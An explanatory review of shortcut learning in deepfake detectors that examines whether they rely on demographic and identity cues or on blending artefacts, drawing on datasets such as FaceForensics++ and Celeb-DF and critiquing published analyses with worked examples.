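# Shortcut learning in deepfake detection: demographic and identity cues in place of forgery artefacts

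## Deepfake detectors, forgery artefacts and shortcuts: the background

A deepfake is a picture or video of a face that software has altered or generated, and a deepfake detector is a program, usually a neural network, that estimates whether a given face is one. In *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) made heatmaps showing the estimated importance of each part of the face to one detector's output. The highlighted areas were mainly the lips for men and the upper face for women, and they included the nose more often for Black men than for white men. They concluded that the detector confuses demographic attributes with evidence of forgery. Demographic attributes used this way would be a shortcut, which in machine learning means a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes an image real or fake, so it fails when the data change.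 Whether the heatmaps support this conclusion depends on what else could cause these differences, starting with how the fakes are made.

### How a face swap is made

A face swap puts one person's face (the inserted face) into footage of someone else (the host video). Papers also use the terms "source", "donor" and "target", not always consistently. *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the method behind many of the swaps then in circulation. Software finds the face in each host frame, marks landmarks such as the eyes and jawline, and uses them to align the face to a standard position. An autoencoder then redraws the face, using one network, the encoder, to compress it into a short code and another, the decoder, to rebuild a face from that code. Everyone shares one encoder, but each person has a separate decoder, so the code comes to hold what varies within any face, such as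 expression, while each decoder holds one person's looks. Passing the host's face through the encoder and then the other person's decoder produces the inserted face with the host's expression. The software warps this face back into the frame, trims it with a mask computed from the landmarks, and smooths the edge.

Each of these steps can leave a forgery artefact, a trace of the manipulation itself. The early autoencoders produced faces only 64 or 128 pixels across, which look soft next to the rest of a sharp frame. Skin colours may not match. Small landmark errors from frame to frame make the face flicker. If the mask stops at the eyebrows, the host's own brows can show above the new ones. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, avoided this by extending the mask over the forehead. They also blended only a narrow strip along the mask's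 edge, because blending the whole face tended to produce an average of the two people. This strip, the blending seam, is a leading candidate for the cue that swap detectors use most.

Reenactment changes a person's facial expressions but keeps their identity. *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) used Face2Face, which fits a 3D model to the face in each of two videos and copies 76 expression parameters per frame from one to the other. Full synthesis has no host video; a generator creates the entire picture from a text prompt or another image. *A Large-scale Universal Evaluation Benchmark For Face Forgery Detection* (Bei, Lou and colleagues, 2024) separates full-image generation from local editing, which includes swaps, reenactment and smaller alterations such as adding a beard or glasses. The type of forgery affects which shortcuts a detector can learn. Only a swap brings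 a second person into the picture, so a detector can learn only from swaps that a mismatch between face and surroundings means "fake". A fully synthetic face has no seam, though it may carry a pixel pattern typical of its generator.

A deepfake image contains identity and demographic cues as well as forgery artefacts. Identity cues, such as the proportions of the face, the shape of the nose or a scar, distinguish one person from another. Demographic cues correlate with perceived gender, race, skin tone or age, and include skin colour, facial hair, make-up and wrinkles. These categories overlap. A beard, for example, helps to identify its wearer and also correlates with gender. A colour mismatch at the seam between an inserted face and its host is a true forgery artefact, but it tends to be stronger when the two differ in skin tone.

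### From a face crop to a verdict

The detector of Rössler and colleagues tracks the face through the video, cuts out a region 1.3 times the size of the face, and classifies each frame separately. The layers of the network turn the crop into a list of numbers, the features *h*. A last layer combines them into a score,

s = σ(w · h + b),

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The verdict is "fake" if *s* exceeds a threshold τ. Training adjusts the whole network until fakes score high and real faces score low. Nothing in that objective mentions manipulation. Any property of the images that separates the two piles will reduce the training error, whether or not it has anything to do with forgery.

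Suppose a detector gives four fakes the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four real faces 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, it catches three of the four fakes, a true positive rate (TPR) of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the four real faces, a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 stops it flagging that real face but makes it miss another fake, so the FPR drops to 0 and the TPR to 50%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real faces flagged equals the share of fakes missed, which in this example is 25% at a threshold of 0.5. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image. The fake scores higher in thirteen of the sixteen possible pairs here, so the AUC is 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

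Because the AUC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, it can hide large differences in error rates between groups. Trinh and Liu (2021), in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection*, fixed each detector's threshold on one dataset and applied it to faces from others. One detector had similar AUCs for white men (0.972) and Asian women (0.948), but at the fixed threshold it flagged 6.8% of the white men's real faces as fake and 22.4% of the Asian women's.

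Four datasets recur in this research:

- FaceForensics++ (FF++) has 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes made with two swapping methods (DeepFakes and FaceSwap) and two reenactment methods (Face2Face and NeuralTextures), along with manipulation masks that mark the altered pixels.
- Celeb-DF has 590 real interview clips of 59 celebrities, 88.1% of them white, and 5,639 swaps made with a single improved method.
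- DFD, which Dufour and Gully (2019), in *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research*, announced for Google and Jigsaw, has 363 real videos of 28 paid actors and 3,068 swaps between randomly chosen pairs.
- DFDC, from Facebook, has 128,154 clips of 960 paid actors, 104,500 of them fake, made with eight methods.

All four date from 2019 and 2020, and larger collections now exist, such as *Celeb-DF++* (2025), which covers 22 forgery methods. Research on demographic cues has been slow to adopt them. Cheng and colleagues and *FairReL* (2026) both train on FF++ and then test on collections the detector was not trained on (cross-dataset tests).

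### Shortcuts and ordinary loss of accuracy

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort the rules a network might learn by where each one fails. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the images differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works in all three cases. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons, but the stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it does well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to guessing once the shapes move. In a real case, a classifier meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise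 the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

A good score on held-out data from the same collection therefore does not show whether a detector relies on shortcuts. Rössler and colleagues split FF++ into 720 training, 140 validation and 140 test videos, and any accidental link between certain faces and the label "fake" in one part is likely to appear in the others. Collecting more data in the same way does not help either, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, because the new data contains the same link.

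However, a detector can fail on new data without having learned a shortcut. In the tests of Cheng and colleagues, Xception, a widely used image network, had an AUC of 0.98 on FF++, 0.71 on Celeb-DF and 0.61 on DFDC. A drop of that size has several possible causes. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fake speech, offers a way to separate them. It distinguishes traces inherent in the synthesis, incidental properties of the production process (such as the length of the silence before a fake voice starts), and outside conditions such as compression, which affect real and fake recordings alike. A change in outside conditions is domain shift, and it makes almost any detector worse, including one that learned the right features. A shortcut requires both that an incidental property correlates with the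 label in the training data and that the detector's internal representation encodes that property.

Heavy compression that removes the seams in a forged face will make even a sound detector less accurate. A detector that has learned to associate Asian women's faces with the label "fake" will misclassify authentic photographs of Asian women, even sharp ones. In an intermediate case, a detector may have learned a real forgery artefact that only one face-swapping method produces. It will then miss fakes made by other methods, even though it uses no demographic cue.

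### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Writing on this subject tends to slide between four statements:

1. The detector's features contain demographic information.
2. The detector's output depends on that information.
3. The detector's heatmaps differ by group.
4. The detector's error rates differ by group.

Each requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers test features with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's features to see what it can predict from them. To test whether the output depends on a property, they need an intervention, in which they change the property, hold the rest of the image fixed, and check whether the score changes. For heatmaps and error rates, they only need to compare groups.

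Suppose a detector is built on a network that was first trained on ordinary photographs. A probe can easily predict gender from the network's features, but the detector's last layer gives that information no weight, so scores, heatmaps and error rates can all be the same for men and women. If the detector then added 0.03 to the score of every woman's face, its output would depend on gender. But no verdict would change if no score was within 0.03 of the threshold, and a heatmap spread evenly over the face would look the same for both groups.

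A different detector might use only one feature, the strength of the strongest seam anywhere in the face. If the swapping software happened to leave its seams at the mouth in men and at the hairline in women, this detector's heatmaps would differ sharply by gender, even though its one feature would carry no information about gender and its error rates would be equal for men and women. Finally, if the seams were in the same place for everyone but the women's videos were compressed more heavily, the detector would miss more fakes of women. Its heatmaps would nevertheless match across genders, and changing only a person's gender would not change any score.

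The two claims are not fully independent. A score cannot depend on something the features lack, and if error rates differ between groups, the scores contain at least a faint statistical trace of the group. Proof that the output depends on gender therefore also shows that the features contain information about gender. The reverse does not follow, and many arguments in the literature overreach here. *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection* (2024), for example, traces unfairness on new data partly to entangled demographic and forgery features in the detector. This entanglement bears on what the features contain, and it makes it plausible, but does not establish, that the output depends on demographic information.

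### Where the demographic labels come from

All four claims require sorting faces into groups, but none of the four datasets came with usable labels, so either a person has to label the faces by eye or a classifier has to predict the labels.

Trinh and Liu had three graduate annotators view five frames of each person in FF++ and choose among two perceived genders and five perceived races, with the majority choice used as the label. The annotators agreed in 75.93% of pairwise comparisons, which Trinh and Liu call high for so many categories. But the figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which is more likely when one label is common, and 61.7% of the real videos in FF++ show people labelled white.

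Racial categories also vary in meaning between datasets. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a race classifier on each of four face datasets that nominally use the same categories, and found that accuracy fell by 5% to 20% when a classifier was tested against the other datasets' labels. Agreement among the classifiers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black and 0.615 for faces labelled white. Khan and Fu suspect that the higher agreement on Black faces reflects a narrow stereotype, because agreement was 0.89 on Gambian faces but only 0.58 on Ethiopian ones.

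Automatic labelling scales better. Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Face*, trained classifiers for gender and age, estimated skin tone from the dominant colour of the skin pixels, and checked samples against the majority view of three people. Their gender labels were right for 92.3% of a random sample from DFD, compared with 70.9% for the older labels used in earlier work on fair detectors. On Celeb-DF the two sets were close, at 91.2% and 89.6%.

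An error rate like the one in the older DFD labels is enough to distort a comparison. If the mistakes are random and the two groups are equally large, labels that are 70.9% correct shrink a true gap of ten percentage points between men and women to about four. Non-random mistakes can create a gap. If a classifier mislabels mostly dark or blurred faces, the difficult images end up disproportionately in one group.

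The usual demographic groupings also leave people out. *FairReL*, for example, uses two genders and three races, and drops everyone annotated as "Others". Face swaps are also hard to label because they combine two people. The facial features come from one person and the hair, ears and neck often come from the other, so a single label has no clear meaning when the two differ in perceived gender or race. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many generated faces are also too ambiguous to label and correspond to no real person whose gender or age could be checked.

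## How training data link certain faces to the label "fake"

A demographic cue can become a shortcut only if it correlates with the label "real" or "fake" in the training data. The strength of that correlation depends on whose videos a dataset's makers collect as real, whose faces they insert to make the fakes, and whose footage they insert those faces into.

### How much a group's share reveals

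In a hypothetical training set, one group makes up 10% of the fakes and 5% of the real videos. Faces from this group are twice as common among the fakes, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The detector's last layer computes the sum w · h + b, which estimates the log-odds of "fake", and σ then converts it into a score. Independent pieces of evidence add up on a logarithmic scale, so membership of the group adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum.

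This is enough to change some verdicts. If everything else in a real photograph adds up to −0.5, the photograph scores 0.38 without the group cue and passes at a threshold of 0.5. With the cue, it scores 0.55 and fails. A photograph that starts at −5 only moves from 0.007 to 0.013, so it passes either way. The cue therefore mostly harms people whose pictures are borderline for some other reason, such as blur or compression.

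A classifier gains little during training from learning a cue this weak. With equal numbers of fake and real videos, a classifier that used only group membership would be right 52.5% of the time. Cues to a single person or scene can be far stronger. If someone appears in the training set only in fakes, recognising that person is enough to label those videos correctly.

Group membership helps predict whether a video is fake only if the group's share of the fakes differs from its share of the real videos. A high percentage of fakes within a group doesn't establish this. FF++ has four fakes for every real video, so a group whose videos are 80% fake matches the dataset as a whole.

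### Whose face goes into whose video

By Trinh and Liu's labels, women appear in 58.3% of the real videos in FF++, while fewer than 5% show Black or Indian people. Using the dataset's list of which videos were combined to make the fakes, they found that 428 of 720 combinations (59.44%) were irregular swaps, meaning that the inserted face and the host differed in perceived gender or race. Of the 255 swaps that used a white woman's face, 154 put it on another white woman. Of the 66 that used an Asian woman's face, 40 put it on a white woman and only about 7% on another Asian woman. Trinh and Liu infer that because detectors encounter Asian women's faces mostly in irregular swaps, these detectors are more likely to learn a correlation between Asian facial features and fakeness.

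The counts show that fakes with an Asian woman's face are usually irregular, but this alone doesn't make her group a predictor of the label. Such faces would also have to be more common among the fakes than among the real videos, and the design of FF++ tends to prevent this. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) explains that the swaps run in both directions, so if video 000 receives the face from video 003, then video 003 receives the face from video 000. Each person is therefore a host once and an inserted face once for every method. As long as both videos are in the same split, every group has the same share of the inserted faces as of the real videos. Trinh and Liu's figures are consistent with this, since White people supply 58.75% of the inserted faces and 61.7% of the real videos, a likelihood ratio of 0.95.

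Their second set of fakes, called Blended Images, has no such safeguard. It comes from Face X-ray, a detector trained to mark blending seams. Each fake blends a region cut from one real face into another, the host. For each host, the procedure searches 5,000 images for the face whose 68 landmarks lie closest to the host's. It may pick some faces very often and others never, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the groups' shares. In a sample of one million of these images, 65.45% were irregular. Among the 96,443 with an Asian woman's face inserted, 35.3% had a white woman as host, 21% an Asian woman and 14% a Hispanic woman.

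The share of irregular swaps is similar in the two sets, but the detectors trained on them behaved differently. Xception trained on FF++ alone flagged real Asian women as fake slightly less often than real faces overall. With Blended Images added, it flagged them about twice as often as real faces overall. Irregular swaps alone cannot explain that difference. Trinh and Liu concede that they cannot pinpoint the source of the bias and that Blended Images may not be fully responsible. Isolating the effect of irregular swaps would require training two detectors on the same people, one with regular swaps and one with irregular swaps, and comparing their scores on real faces.

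### When a mismatch is good evidence

An irregular swap does contain evidence of forgery. If the inner face differs in perceived gender or race from the head around it, the combination can look wrong even where the seam is invisible. A detector that responds to this mismatch has learned a real effect of how these fakes were made.

However, at most 856 of the 2,880 FF++ training fakes, or 30%, can contain a mismatch, because two of the four methods are reenactments, which bring in no second face. Mismatches may be absent from other datasets. Nadimpalli and Rattani (2022), in *GBDF*, found no cross-gender swaps in Celeb-DF and a negligible number in DeeperForensics-1.0, a large collection of face swaps made with paid actors.

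The same cue can also become a shortcut. To use it correctly, a detector must learn to look for the combination of an Asian woman's inner face with a white woman's hair and neck, since neither is suspicious alone. Because the swaps run both ways, the 66 inserted Asian women's faces imply only about 66 real training videos of Asian women from which a detector could learn what ordinary combinations look like. It might treat Asian features next to light brown hair as a sign of forgery, and then flag a real video of an Asian woman with dyed hair. It might even respond to the inner face alone, since with so few real examples the mistake would add little to the training error. Both errors are plausible, but nobody has shown that a detector trained on FF++ makes either.

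Nadimpalli and Rattani labelled only gender, so they report a much lower share of irregular swaps in FF++ (35.12%) than Trinh and Liu do. Trinh and Liu also count swaps across race, such as a white woman's face on an Asian woman. If everything else matched, the 24-percentage-point difference would be swaps across race within one gender. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because different annotators supplied the labels, and Nadimpalli and Rattani at one point describe their figure as a share of all FF++ videos, including real ones. On that reading, the share among the fakes would be a little above 40%.

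Nadimpalli and Rattani then built a dataset without face swaps across gender. GBDF (Gender Balanced DeepFake Dataset) has 10,000 videos from FF++, Celeb-DF and DeeperForensics-1.0, 5,000 for each gender, with one real video for every four fakes. Most of the people in it are white. They use 70% of the dataset for training and 30% for testing, and nobody appears in both parts. Leaving out swaps across gender stops a detector from learning the gender mismatch, either as a valid cue or as a shortcut. The dataset may still contain swaps across race.

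A dataset with equal numbers of videos of men and women can still link gender to the label "fake". Suppose women appeared in 800 of GBDF's 2,000 real videos and 4,200 of its 8,000 fakes. Each gender would still have 5,000 videos, but women would appear in 40% of the real videos and 52.5% of the fakes. A fake would then be about 1.3 times as likely as a real video to show a woman. To remove the link, a dataset needs the same ratio of real to fake videos within each group.

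### The causal diagram

Recent papers describe the problem with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the version of Fu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Unbiased Deepfake Detection via Token-Level Shuffling and Mixing*, only the forgery traces determine the label. The image depends on those traces too, but also on its content (such as the person, the hair and the background) and on where things are in the frame. No arrow runs from content to label, so content ought to be useless for telling real from fake. It becomes useful through a confounder *U*, an unobserved common cause of content and forgery:

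image ← content ← *U* → forgery traces → label

Statisticians call this a backdoor path. *U* largely represents how the makers assembled the dataset. If they forged mostly videos of certain people, recognising those people helps to predict the label, even though their identity does not make a video fake. In the invented example above, *U* is whatever decision gave one group 10% of the fakes and 5% of the real videos. The two-way swaps of FF++ should close this path for demographic groups, but the landmark search behind Blended Images could open it.

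Removing the link between faces and the label "fake" requires making image content independent of forgery. Fu and colleagues approximate this by mixing pieces of the network's internal representations of two training images with the same label. This breaks up particular combinations of face and background. But a group that supplies 10% of the fakes will still supply about 10% of the pieces in the mixed fakes, so its likelihood ratio stays roughly the same.

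Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar diagram in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*. They describe the harmful path as running from *U* through identity and background directly to the label, but in their equations the label depends only on forgery traces. Identity and background can therefore be linked to the label only through *U*, as in Fu and colleagues' diagram. In both papers the diagram is an assumption about how the data arose, and neither paper estimates the strength of the link for any demographic group.

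Wang and colleagues also studied the features of CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts and now a common starting point for detectors. They took 100,000 features, each describing one small patch of an image, from each of five deepfake datasets and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these features vary most. The first 32 of 1,024 directions accounted for more than 75% of the variance. The researchers conclude that a few dominant directions mainly encode information irrelevant to forgery, such as identity and background, and obscure the traces of manipulation.

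The analysis measured how concentrated the variance is. The label "irrelevant" is based on heatmaps in which CLIP responds to people and backgrounds before any training on fakes. The analysis used no identity or demographic labels, so it does not show whether any of the 32 directions encodes gender, race or a particular person. A direction can also have large variance without affecting a detector's output.

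A second experiment tests usefulness more directly. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on FF++ that removes 32 directions from the features at each of CLIP's last 12 layers. The detector learned these directions in training, so they are not the ones from the variance analysis. The researchers then retrained the classifier on only the removed part. Its AUC on Celeb-DF was 0.544, close to chance, compared with 0.763 for unmodified CLIP and 0.901 for the features that remained after the removal. The removed directions evidently hold little that helps to recognise fakes in new data. But a shortcut would also have to predict the label well on FF++ itself, and the researchers tested the removed part only on other datasets. The result is therefore equally consistent with a shortcut and with features unrelated to the label.

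### Real/fake pairs

Paired training sets can weaken this link in the data itself by including, with every fake, the real video that was altered to make it. The two videos share a room, clothes, hair, lighting and camera. Any feature with the same value in both adds the same amount to both scores, so giving it more weight reduces the error on one video and increases it on the other. To tell them apart, a detector has to use something that the manipulation changed.

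Pairing each face-swapped video with its original balances the people in the original videos but not the people whose faces are inserted. If a dataset put Asian women's faces into white women's videos and never the reverse, Asian features would be more common among the fakes, even if it included every original video. Balancing both groups requires pairing and swaps in both directions.

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, tested pairing with GenD, a detector that adjusts 0.03% of the parameters of a large pretrained image network. They drew 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from FF++. All 40 had the same real videos and the same number of fakes, but in the unpaired sets no fake had its host video among the real ones. They measured the AUC on 14 other datasets, and the average was higher for the paired sets on every one.

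| Test dataset | AUC, unpaired training | AUC, paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 0.810 | 0.915 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 0.802 | 0.883 |
| KoDF (Korean participants) | 0.785 | 0.848 |
| DFD | 0.924 | 0.953 |
| DFDC | 0.797 | 0.804 |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.853 | 0.900 |

The gain ranges from more than ten points on Celeb-DF to less than one on DFDC. Detectors trained on unpaired data also fitted the training videos faster and did worse on validation data from other datasets. Yermakov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced the image network with CLIP, and when they trained on Celeb-DF or FakeAVCeleb instead of FF++.

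Because the training sets differed only in which fakes they contained, this is good evidence that pairing itself improves generalisation. Yermakov and colleagues' explanation, shortcut learning, is a natural one, but the shortcut need not have been demographic. In an unpaired set, each host video appears under only one label, so a detector can get a training example right by recognising a wall or a shirt. The shares of white or Asian faces would differ between the fakes and the real videos only by chance, so memorising scenes and individuals would help a detector fit the training data much more than learning anything about groups.

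Yermakov and colleagues reviewed the 300 worst errors that a detector trained on paired data made on about 60,000 test videos. Black and Asian faces recurred among these errors, as did glasses and poor image quality, and the researchers interpreted this as ethnic bias. However, they did not compare subgroups in this experiment, and showing that the detector has a higher error rate on Black or Asian faces would require knowing how common each group is in the test videos. Some of the Asian faces came from KoDF, where nearly any error would involve an Asian face.

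## Identity or blending seams: what detectors learn besides the label

Pairing each fake with its host video helps detectors transfer to new datasets, but it doesn't show what the unpaired detectors were relying on. The two main candidates are identity and the blending seam. A detector that relies on identity learns which faces look like the "fake" people in its training set. One that relies on the seam learns to find the edge of the pasted region and misses fakes without one. A detector that learns identity can easily pick up demographic cues too, because the features that tell people apart also carry information about gender, race and age.

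### A face that matches neither person

A perfect swap would show the inserted person with the host's expression. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Implicit Identity Leakage* that real swaps lose some of the inserted person's features and keep some of the host's. Pasting a swapped face back into a picture of the inserted person visibly changes that person's appearance.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out for the Confusing Faces*, measured how closely 1,000 swapped faces from Celeb-DF resembled the host and the inserted person. They used ArcFace, a face-recognition network that turns each face into a list of numbers and produces similar lists for photographs of the same person. The swapped faces were about as similar to the host as to the inserted person. They resembled the inserted person much more than two strangers resemble each other, but less than two genuine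 photographs of one person do. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating identity from the host's expression and head pose, which a swap has to keep.

Dong and colleagues argue that face swaps give detectors a shortcut. In the training data, the faces labelled "real" belong to actual people, while those labelled "fake" fall between two people's faces and belong to nobody. A detector can reduce its training error by learning which faces, or which kinds of face, have each label. In a new dataset, with other people and other swapping software, that division no longer matches real and fake, so the detector classifies people by their looks. They call this implicit identity leakage, because the network learns identity without receiving identity labels.

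This argument doesn't explain why detectors score close to 1 on FF++ test videos. FF++ has roughly one person per video, so the people in the test videos are mostly new to the detector, and remembering individuals cannot produce such scores. The detector would have to rely on some general sign that a face is a mixture of two people, and it is unclear what this would be, since a mixture of two strangers looks like a third stranger. Any such sign would be a forgery artefact, because the manipulation created it, though it might be specific to the swapping method. The argument also explains little about reenactment, which is meant to leave identity unchanged and accounted for two of the five kinds of fake in Dong and colleagues' training data.

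### Identity in the frozen features

Dong and colleagues trained five common image networks (three sizes of ResNet, plus Xception and EfficientNet-b3) to tell real from fake faces in FF++. They froze each network and trained a linear probe on its features to identify the person in the picture. They repeated the probing on Celeb-DF and on LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a face-recognition dataset. The probes could identify people in all three datasets to varying degrees, even though the detectors had not been trained on Celeb-DF or LFW. Probes on stronger networks, such as EfficientNet-b3, identified people better.

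The features therefore contain identity information, but deepfake training may not have put it there. Networks of this kind are usually first trained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and may already have features that help to tell faces apart. Probing the same networks before deepfake training would show how much identity information they already contained. A probe also doesn't show whether the detector's verdict depends on that information.

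Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested in *SELFI* whether identity features alone can expose a fake. They froze a face-recognition network that had not been trained on deepfakes and trained only a small real/fake classifier on its output, using one FF++ method at a time. Classifiers trained on face swaps transferred fairly well. In one case, the AUC fell from 0.846 on the training method to 0.745 on another. A classifier trained on Face2Face had an AUC of 0.826 on Face2Face fakes but only 0.523 on DeepFakes. A classifier trained on NeuralTextures had an AUC of only 0.608 on NeuralTextures fakes.

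Face2Face is a reenactment method, which changes a person's expression but keeps their identity, so the Face2Face result is odd if the network's output describes only identity. The output probably also carries traces of the rendering, which the classifier picks up. The "identity features" in this literature are the features of a network trained to recognise people, and they can contain more than identity.

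Kim and colleagues then added these features to a CLIP-based detector. For each image, a small network sets a weight ρ between 0 and 1, and the detector uses ρ times the identity features plus (1 − ρ) times the CLIP features. After training on FF++, the mean AUC on Celeb-DF, DFD and a preview version of DFDC rose from 0.806 to 0.862, while AUC on the full DFDC fell from 0.810 to 0.796. The higher mean suggests that identity information does not always hurt generalisation.

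The weighting is less convincing. When the researchers replaced the face-recognition network with an untrained one, the mean AUC over four datasets fell from 0.807 to 0.548. A weight that could reliably suppress unhelpful features would have gone to 0 and kept the original performance.

### The interaction score

To show that a detector's output depends on identity, Dong and colleagues had to work out how much of the output comes from it. They reasoned that no single part of a face determines who it is. Identity comes from the eyes, nose and mouth in combination, so they isolated the part of the output that arises only when patches of the image appear together. Let *N* be the set of all patches, and let *f*(*S*) be the detector's output when only the patches in *S* are visible and the rest of the image is blank. The interaction score is

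I([N]) = [f(N) − f(∅)] − Σᵢ [f({i}) − f(∅)].

The first bracket is the change in output from a blank image to the whole face. Subtracting the sum of the changes that each patch causes on its own leaves the joint effect. The formula comes from the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. Here there are no other players to average over, so the formula uses only the outputs for the whole face, the blank image and the single patches.

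In an invented example, a face image is divided into three patches containing the forehead, eyes and mouth. The detector's output is 0.10 for a blank image, 0.20 for the forehead alone, 0.25 for the eyes alone, 0.15 for the mouth alone and 0.90 for the whole face. The whole face raises the output by 0.80 over the blank image, while the single patches raise it by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, or 0.30 in total. The interaction score is the difference, 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If the detector added up independent evidence from each patch, the score would be 0.

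Dong and colleagues divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid, computed the interaction score, and used it instead of the detector's output to rank real and fake images. Across the five networks, the score's AUC ranged from 0.815 to 0.996 on FF++ and from 0.444 to 0.495 on Celeb-DF. They conclude that identity helps a detector on familiar data but misleads it on new data.

Neither half of that conclusion follows. The score captures every joint effect of patches, and identity is only one of these. If a detector responded only to a difference in colour between the forehead and the cheeks, no single patch would reveal that difference, so the detector's entire output would count as interaction, even if it could not tell one person from another. Mismatched lighting, a seam that crosses several patches and inconsistent sharpness would have the same effect.

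The calculation also relies on very unnatural images. A single visible patch covers 1/256 of the picture, surrounded by blank space, and its sharp edges could trigger a detector that responds to seams. Small errors also add up, so if each patch alone shifted the output by a meaningless 0.01, the total would be 2.56.

The Celeb-DF figures fit a useless cue better than a misleading one. A cue that systematically misled the detector would push the AUC far below 0.5. The usual Celeb-DF test set has 178 real and 340 fake videos. With that many independent videos, an uninformative score would usually give an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.55 by chance. Four of the five networks are inside that range, and the fifth, at 0.444, is just outside. All five are below 0.5, but they were trained on the same data and tested on the same videos, so these aren't five independent results.

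An earlier paper by the same group is in some tension with the claim that detectors rely on identity. In *Explaining Deepfake Detection by Analysing Image Matching*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) mapped how much each image patch contributed to a detector's output. They also trained two further networks, one to recognise the host in a fake and the other to recognise the inserted person, and mapped the patches that mattered to those. In 48 of 50 combinations of detector, forgery method and recognition network, the detector drew more on patches that mattered little for recognising either person. In the two exceptions, a detector was tested on a forgery method missing from its training data. The two papers do not strictly contradict each other, because one measures individual patches and the other their joint effect. But the earlier result suggests that on familiar data, detectors mostly use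 parts of the image that reveal little about who is in it.

### Making the detector work locally

In *Implicit Identity Leakage*, Dong and colleagues try to reduce a detector's reliance on identity by making it find forgeries in small areas of the face. They reason that a small area does not reveal who the person is.

Training such a detector requires fakes whose altered area is known. To make them, the researchers take a fake frame and the matching host frame, and choose a window of random size, from 40 pixels across to the full 224. They place the window where the two frames differ most in structure and blend only that part of the fake into the host frame. This produces a partial swap with a box around the altered area. A module at the end of the network predicts whether each of many candidate boxes of different sizes contains an artefact, and adjusts the box's position. The training objective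 combines the errors on these boxes with the error on the overall real-or-fake prediction.

The parts of the remedy were tested on a ResNet-34 trained on FF++. "Augmentation" here means random cropping, blur, noise and JPEG compression of the training images.

| Training | FF++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.641 | 0.487 |
| With partial swaps | 0.987 | 0.764 | 0.600 |
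| With augmentation | 0.997 | 0.801 | 0.625 |
| With augmentation and partial swaps | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.679 |
| With augmentation, partial swaps and the local module | 0.997 | 0.912 | 0.715 |

The remedy clearly improves transfer, but it's much less clear that it does so by removing identity cues. More than half of the gain on Celeb-DF comes from augmentation. Dong and colleagues argue that augmentation may disrupt identity information to some degree, but slight blurring or compression leaves people recognisable and does far more damage to the fine pixel patterns typical of one dataset or generator. Partial swaps do make real and fake images differ less in identity, since most of the face is the host's own, but they also put seams in many new places, so a detector trained on them gets better at finding seams.

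A probe trained to recognise people from the features of the improved ResNet-34 learned more slowly and was less accurate than one trained on the features of the ordinary version. Identity information therefore fell along with transfer errors. The identity account predicts this, but it would also happen if the local module directed the network towards small-scale artefacts and identity information was lost as a by-product.

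A further experiment suggests that at least some of the gain is unrelated to identity. Dong and colleagues combined their method with self-blended images, which are imitation fakes made by slightly altering a copy of a real photograph and blending the face from one version into the other. The real and fake training images therefore show the same people, so identity cannot predict the label. Adding the new method still raised the AUC from 0.724 to 0.796 on DFDC and from 0.932 to 0.942 on Celeb-DF.

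The method does not always help. The researchers trained Xception on one FF++ forgery method at a time and tested it on the other three. The method raised the AUC in ten of the twelve cases, but it lowered the AUC of a detector trained on FaceSwap from 0.687 to 0.499 on NeuralTextures, and that of one trained on DeepFakes from 0.804 to 0.690.

### The Alpha Blending Hypothesis

The rival explanation comes from the group behind GenD. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, propose that recent detectors, when they judge single frames, mainly search for traces of alpha blending. This is the last step of many manipulations, in which software mixes the new face into the original frame:

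I = M ⊙ I_F + (1 − M) ⊙ I_B

Here I_F is the manipulated face, I_B is the background frame, M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is 1 in the middle of the face, where the new face completely replaces the old one, and 0 outside the face. At the edge, a pixel with M = 0.3, a face brightness of 200 and a background brightness of 100 gets a brightness of 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130. This produces a strip of mixed pixels, and sharpness, noise and colour can differ from one side of the strip to the other.

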